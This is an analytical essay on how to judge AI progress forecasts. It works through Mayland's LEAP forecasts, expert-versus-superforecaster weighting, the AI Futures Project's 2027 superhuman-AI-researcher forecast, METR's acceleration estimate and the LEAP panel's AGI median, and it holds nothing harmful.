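
When a forecaster has published their reasoning, these questions help to show how much of it supports the number:

1. What exactly is the number a probability of, under the rules that will settle the question?
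2. Which past cases does the writer start from, and would another reasonable choice give a very different answer?
3. Does the number follow from the reasons? Redo the arithmetic where possible.
4. Does the writer give an independent reason against the forecast, and does it affect the number?
5. If the argument has several steps, does each probability assume that the earlier ones succeeded, and has the writer considered other routes?
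6. Which claims does the writer take on trust, and from whom?
7. What news would change the forecast, and by how much?

In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviews Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-authored research on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. One LEAP question was what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars in 2027 and 2030. Mayland first checked how "self-driving" was defined and whether the definition might change. He then checked that the institute's starting figure, 0.27% at the end of 2024, was measured the same way as the later figures would be.

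His median forecasts were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which he said assumed that the share would double every year. His arithmetic is right: three doublings of 0.27% give 2.2%, and six give 17.3%. The panel's median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. They therefore disagree about the growth rate, which anyone can check against each year's figures.

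Mayland also did a *pre-mortem*, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast was wrong and asks why. He considered that an accident could bring stricter regulation, or that Tesla could turn large numbers of existing cars into driverless taxis. He noted that a single year without growth would make a big difference, and it would halve his 2030 forecast to about 9%. He gave no range in the interview, but these possibilities imply a wide one.

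His other forecast does less well on the second question. He put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He rejected a base rate of one solution in 25 years because the problems were on average about 100 years old when he made the forecast. Counting all those years gives one solution in about 700 years of work on seven problems, which implies roughly a 12% chance that one of the remaining six is solved by 2040. The rate he rejected implies about 46%. But the Clay Mathematics Institute chose only unsolved problems in 2000, so the years before then were bound to contain no solutions, and including them makes the rate too low.

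His 80% did not depend much on either figure. He said the biggest influence on his forecast was Demis Hassabis's prediction of an early solution, and he openly treated the question as partly about how far to trust Hassabis. That made his 40% for 2030 about twice the panel's median.

The pre-mortem raises a doubt about that 40%, because Mayland thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI's progress than overestimating it. A forecaster who believes this should normally raise the forecast until the two errors seem equally serious.

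The 2% for 2027 shows why the exact rules come first on the list. Mayland noticed that the Clay institute recognizes a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, so he put the chance close to zero. OpenAI published its solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* in September 2026, so the Clay institute can't recognize it before September 2028. Mayland's 2% will therefore almost certainly get an excellent Brier score. But it came from the two-year rule, and a reader who saw only the number could easily have mistaken it for an estimate of what AI would be able to do by 2027. The Clay institute took seven years to recognize the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and if it takes as long again, the question for 2030 will also resolve as "no".

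## Deciding how much weight a forecast earns

If Dan Mayland's 2% forecast scores well, that will be no reason to trust his dates for AGI. A similar doubt applies to other good records, because someone may forecast next year's test scores well and still have little idea when AI will be able to do most jobs.

### When a short record bears on a long forecast

A forecaster's track record is most informative about new forecasts on the same subject. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on hydrogen. An assessor judging a fusion forecast should therefore check the forecaster's record on large energy projects before their rank in an election forecasting contest.

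The short and long questions should also depend on the same causes. Whether AI passes a mathematics exam next year depends mostly on how fast models improve at tasks with checkable answers. Whether AI can do every office job by 2040 depends on that too, but also on how well models handle work that nobody can check quickly. One test is whether learning the short question's outcome would change a well-informed person's long forecast. If it wouldn't, a correct short forecast gives little reason to trust the forecaster's long one.

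None of this helps if the good record was luck. Superforecasters' skill lasted over hundreds of new questions, but a shorter record may only show that events suited a forecaster's bias. In simulations from *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), some contestants always guessed too high or too low. When events happened unusually often or rarely, some of these biased contestants beat more accurate rivals. The years since 2022 may have favoured habitual optimists about AI in the same way.

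Sarma and colleagues argue that a record on short-term forecasts may not carry over to AGI. A forecaster can be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on an exam by a given date, but badly calibrated on the vaguer, more distant question of when machines will match human intelligence. Neither AI researchers nor superforecasters are expert in both AI and forecasting, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting the researchers' knowledge of AI against the superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a similar difficulty with forecasts of human extinction, where feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

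The best reply builds on Sarma and colleagues' own recommendation to hold tournaments on intermediate milestones. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 must expect certain developments by 2028 and others by 2031. If those fail to appear, the long forecast loses its support. If they do appear, and people who expected AGI much later had thought them unlikely, that is evidence about the process that would produce AGI. The 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues, though on another subject, also offers some support, since a group's accuracy over five years gave some indication of its accuracy over 25.

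This reply is weakest for the last steps before AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Earlier milestones don't test a forecaster's view of that 20%. A short record can therefore count more strongly against a long forecast than for one, because a forecaster who misjudged every step so far has probably misunderstood the process, while one who judged them all correctly may still be wrong about the last.

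### One surprise or four?

The 2022 tournament provides some of the missing evidence about how to weight experts against superforecasters. The last column divides the experts' probability for each AI result by the superforecasters', using the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
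| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios and get about 65. If they all reflect a single bet on fast progress, we should count them only once, using the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 65^(1/4), or about 2.8.

A simple model shows why the second figure is closer. Suppose experts and superforecasters agree that each result has a 90% chance if AI progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow, but experts put the chance of fast progress at 26% and superforecasters at 9%. The chance of any single result is then about 25% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters, which almost matches the averages they actually gave. But the chance of all four is 17% for the experts and 6% for the superforecasters, a ratio of only 2.9. After the first result, both groups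 would already think progress is probably fast, so the other three raise the ratio only slightly.

The real results were slightly less closely linked than this, so the true ratio is probably somewhat above 2.8. To see how much this matters, suppose an assessor who initially trusted the two groups equally about AI wants to combine their forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

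| How the four results count | Weight on experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 5.0% |
| One bet, with a 50% chance that skill doesn't carry over | 62% | 6.0% |
| One bet | 74% | 6.9% |
| Four independent bets | 98% | 8.9% |

The choice between 2.8 and 65 greatly affects how sure the assessor can be that the experts are the better guide. It has much less effect on the combined forecast, which stays between 1% and 9% whatever weights the assessor uses.

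These figures all describe groups. Combining many people's answers improved accuracy considerably in this tournament, so the ratio of 2.8 between two groups doesn't measure how much to prefer one AI researcher to one superforecaster. The ratio may also be out of date, since superforecasters have become less cautious about AI since 2022.

### Combining forecasters

Suppose one physicist gives a fusion plant by 2040 a 60% chance and another gives it 2%. The average of the two probabilities is 31%. Another method is to average the odds. Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to 60%, and odds of about 0.02 to 1 correspond to 2%. The square root of their product is 0.175, which converts back to 15%. (This is a geometric mean. The ordinary average of odds is a poor choice, because one very large number swamps the rest.)

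If two physicists give probabilities of 2% and 60%, averaging the probabilities is right when one of them understands the problem, the other doesn't, and the listener can't tell which. Averaging the odds makes more sense when both are competent and each number is based on how strong that person's evidence is, because 2% then reflects much stronger evidence than 60% does. Few people have shown that their extreme forecasts rest on evidence that strong. In Tetlock's study of political experts, events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time. Averaging probabilities is therefore safer for people without a track record.

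An assessor can give more weight to the forecaster with the better record. If the first physicist deserves three times the weight, the average becomes (3 × 60% + 2%)/4, or about 46%. But the weights should start equal and move only as far as the scored forecasts justify, after allowing for questions that depended on each other. If each forecaster has answered only a few dozen questions, the weights should seldom move far.

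Overlooking shared sources causes bigger errors than choosing weights badly. Suppose a listener gives a technology a 10% chance, and two careful analysts, who started from the same 10%, have each raised it to 30%. Each has moved the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7, which multiplies them by about 3.9. The listener should multiply the odds by 3.9 twice, reaching 62%, if the analysts studied entirely separate evidence, but only once, reaching 30%, if both read the same laboratory report.

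The same problem affects averages. If four people who rely on one report say 60% and a fifth person with separate evidence says 10%, the average is 50%. Averaging within each source first, then between the two sources, gives 35%.

Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They regard agreement between independent methods as stronger evidence than any one method alone. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. The methods may also not be fully independent, because a researcher who answers a survey may already have read about the models and seen the market prices.

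### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a new forecast for the AI Futures Project, on 10 November 2026. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

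The target is clearly defined in principle but hard to check, because it depends on a company's private preferences. Lifland and colleagues call its arrival in 2027 "likely", which most people take to mean a probability between 60% and 85%. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That condition matters because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasts can affect what they predict. A warning that persuaded companies to pause, for example, would make the date wrong. The post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is much less guarded.

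The biggest reason for the forecast was an estimate published five days earlier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

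*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

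METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With a total of 1.9, the part due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. A total of 1.3 would give 1.2, and a total of 3 would give 2.6.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument much harder.

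The AI Futures Project's scenario for 2025 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, and its forecasters have since moved their dates in both directions. The size of those moves and the reasons for them help in judging the forecasts. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team now expected less speed-up from AI before full automation. In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the length of task that AI would need to manage from three years to one because a single new model had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

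Three months later they changed their minds again. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%, and now the whole team thought 2027 likely. His August model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They respond to evidence and publish their mistakes, but the jumps suggest overprecision, since each new set of probabilities made too little allowance for what the next few months would bring.

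**Motives.** Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". The November forecast comes with a call for an urgent pause in AI development, and a date in 2027 makes that call more pressing and vindicates the title that made the team famous. But the team had spent much of 2025 moving its dates away from 2027, which it would hardly have done if it cared only about being vindicated.

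METR had less reason to exaggerate. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's AI, and its staff had not expected so much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic, and said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and may have wanted its progress to look fast. It also controlled the redactions, though these could equally hide evidence in either direction.

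Lifland and colleagues used six methods, and most of the resulting dates fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods will be wrong together if something about Anthropic's recent data is misleading. One method keeps only the runs of the project's model that match METR's estimate. Others extrapolate from the recent pace of progress, Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, or Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks it has automated.

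Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate also means taking dates from the model's most unusual settings, because fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version reached that speed-up. Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why the model failed. A model that has just failed for unknown reasons is a poor guide to what happens next, and its dates could be too early or too late.

### Could AI have doubled the pace?

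The size of the speed-up matters because doubling the overall rate of progress would take much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. If each usually contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, the methods must improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate.

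Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of researchers' speed multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power. To triple the rate with the same computing power, researchers must work nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the speed-up needed is about tenfold. Employees at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

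*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the best reasons to doubt this account. Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later grew uneasy about them. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's formula, twice the expected computing power for experiments would cut the required speed-up of researchers from ninefold to 4.5-fold.

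Tadepalli also finds the employees' reports implausible. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical researcher said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, but the question compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

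People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial used early-2025 tools, and today's are far better, but the programmers' error was in judging their own work. In a later survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even those figures.

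Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents an earlier acceleration around 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason step by step. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and choosing which experiments are worth running is such a task.

Someone who had thought a 1.7-fold AI speed-up very unlikely should consider it more likely after seeing METR's estimate, but how likely depends on their starting probability. Suppose METR would have published a figure like this with probability 0.6 if the speed-up were real, and 0.1 if the true figure were much lower. The likelihood ratio is then 6. Someone who fully believed the project's model, and so started at 4%, should move to 20%. Someone who started at 10% should move to 40%. Someone who thought the model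 might easily be wrong, and started at 20%, should move to 60%.

### The panel's median of 2050

The other forecast comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which responded between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050.

**Definition.** AGI here means an AI system on sale to customers that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times what the human labour would, and more than half of LEAP's panelists must agree that it exists. (A footnote to the results describes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

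This is a harder target than a superhuman AI researcher, so the two headline forecasts don't contradict each other. An AI company could stop needing human researchers in 2027 and still take years to build a system that beats accountants, lawyers and sales managers at an acceptable price. The disagreement is about a second target in the November forecast, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

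The panel's figures need converting before we can compare them. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it did arrive, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. If we spread that evenly over the years, the chance by the end of 2027 is only about 3%. (Combining two medians like this is rough, because different people may have given them.)

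LEAP's experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress in the near term, and no one has tested their longer-term forecasts. The panel has the advantage of pooling hundreds of people's judgments, whereas the November forecast comes from one small team. But the panelists read the same news and papers, so their judgments are far from independent.

The panelists work in many different fields, so they don't all gain from the same answer. People whose skills AI might replace can find it comforting to answer "not soon", but the results don't show how much this affected the panelists' forecasts.

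**Reasoning.** Some of the panel's answers don't fit together well. The institute also asked where AI would rank in 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, well above the 20% that their other answers imply for AGI by 2039. Some of the gap may arise because AI could matter as much as agriculture without passing the AGI test, or because a few high answers can pull an average above the median. Even so, the comparison suggests that 20% is on the low side of what the panel believes.

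**New evidence.** The panel answered six months before METR's estimate and four months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Its members don't usually change their answers quickly. On the question about Silver's scale, the experts' average had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06 in the previous nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the institute asked again today, the experts' median for AGI would probably be earlier, but it might not be by much.

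METR's estimate should also move the panel less than it moved the AI Futures Project. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI late often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because companies would still have to collect data from other kinds of work. Sarma and colleagues describe a version of this view in which AI takes a decade or more after fully automating research to far exceed people in nearly every field. METR measured progress inside one AI company and has no evidence on how quickly AI would improve at other work once research is automated.

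### A range for each question

Start with a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The answer depends on three judgements:

- *The chance that the AI speed-up is really about 1.7 or more.* The calculation above gives 20% to 60%, with 40% in the middle.
- *The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 if it is.* One of the project's central methods gives September 2027, ten months after the forecast. If progress runs at 70% of the expected pace, roughly as it did against the 2025 scenario, ten months become fourteen and the date slips to January 2028. So 50% seems fair, with a range from 35% to 65%.
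- *The chance of arrival by then if it isn't.* The project's August forecasts would then still apply. Kokotajlo gave 50% for a deadline a year later and was the most bullish of the team, so 10% is reasonable, with a range from 5% to 15%.

The middle values give 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most:

| Input | Low value gives | High value gives |
|---|---|---|
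| Speed-up is real (20% to 60%) | 18% | 34% |
| Arrival in time if it is (35% to 65%) | 20% | 32% |
| Arrival in time if it isn't (5% to 15%) | 23% | 29% |
| All three together | 11% | 45% |

A fair range is therefore about 10% to 45%. Even 45% falls short of "likely", mainly because METR's estimate may be too high and the project's dates may slip again. But 26% is a very high probability for such an event within thirteen months, too high to dismiss the forecast. A reader who could see the redacted evidence might reasonably choose a probability well outside the range. A 10% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to prevent the event would lower the 26% to 23%.

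The year 2039 is a better date to test for AGI by LEAP's definition, because the panel's answers cover it directly. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, I put the probability of AGI by 2039 at about 90%, with a range from 75% to 95%. The estimate is not higher because of the doubts about other kinds of work.

If no such researcher arrives by then, an assessor has to combine the two camps. The panel's answer is about 20%, and we can suppose the AI Futures Project's would be 80%. The project has predicted the pace of model improvement more accurately, but AGI here also has to be affordable, on sale and good at every office job, and people who expect fast progress have tended to expect wider effects too soon. Giving the panel twice the project's weight produces (2 × 20% + 80%)/3, or 40%.

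The chance of AGI by 2039 is then 0.26 × 90% + 0.74 × 40%, or 53%. It falls to about 26% with every input at its low end, including the panel's 20%, and rises to about 76% with every input at its high end and 60% in place of the 40%.

This range depends most on the chance of AGI by 2039 *without* a superhuman researcher in 2027. Raising that chance from 20% to 60% raises the result from 38% to 68%. Raising the chance of an early superhuman researcher across its whole range, from 11% to 45%, raises the result only from 46% to 63%. So the chance of an early superhuman researcher, which dominated the argument in November, matters less for 2039 than how quickly AI learns work that is hard to check. A trial on randomly chosen office jobs, repeated every year, would be better evidence of how quickly AI is learning such work than another measurement of progress inside an AI company.
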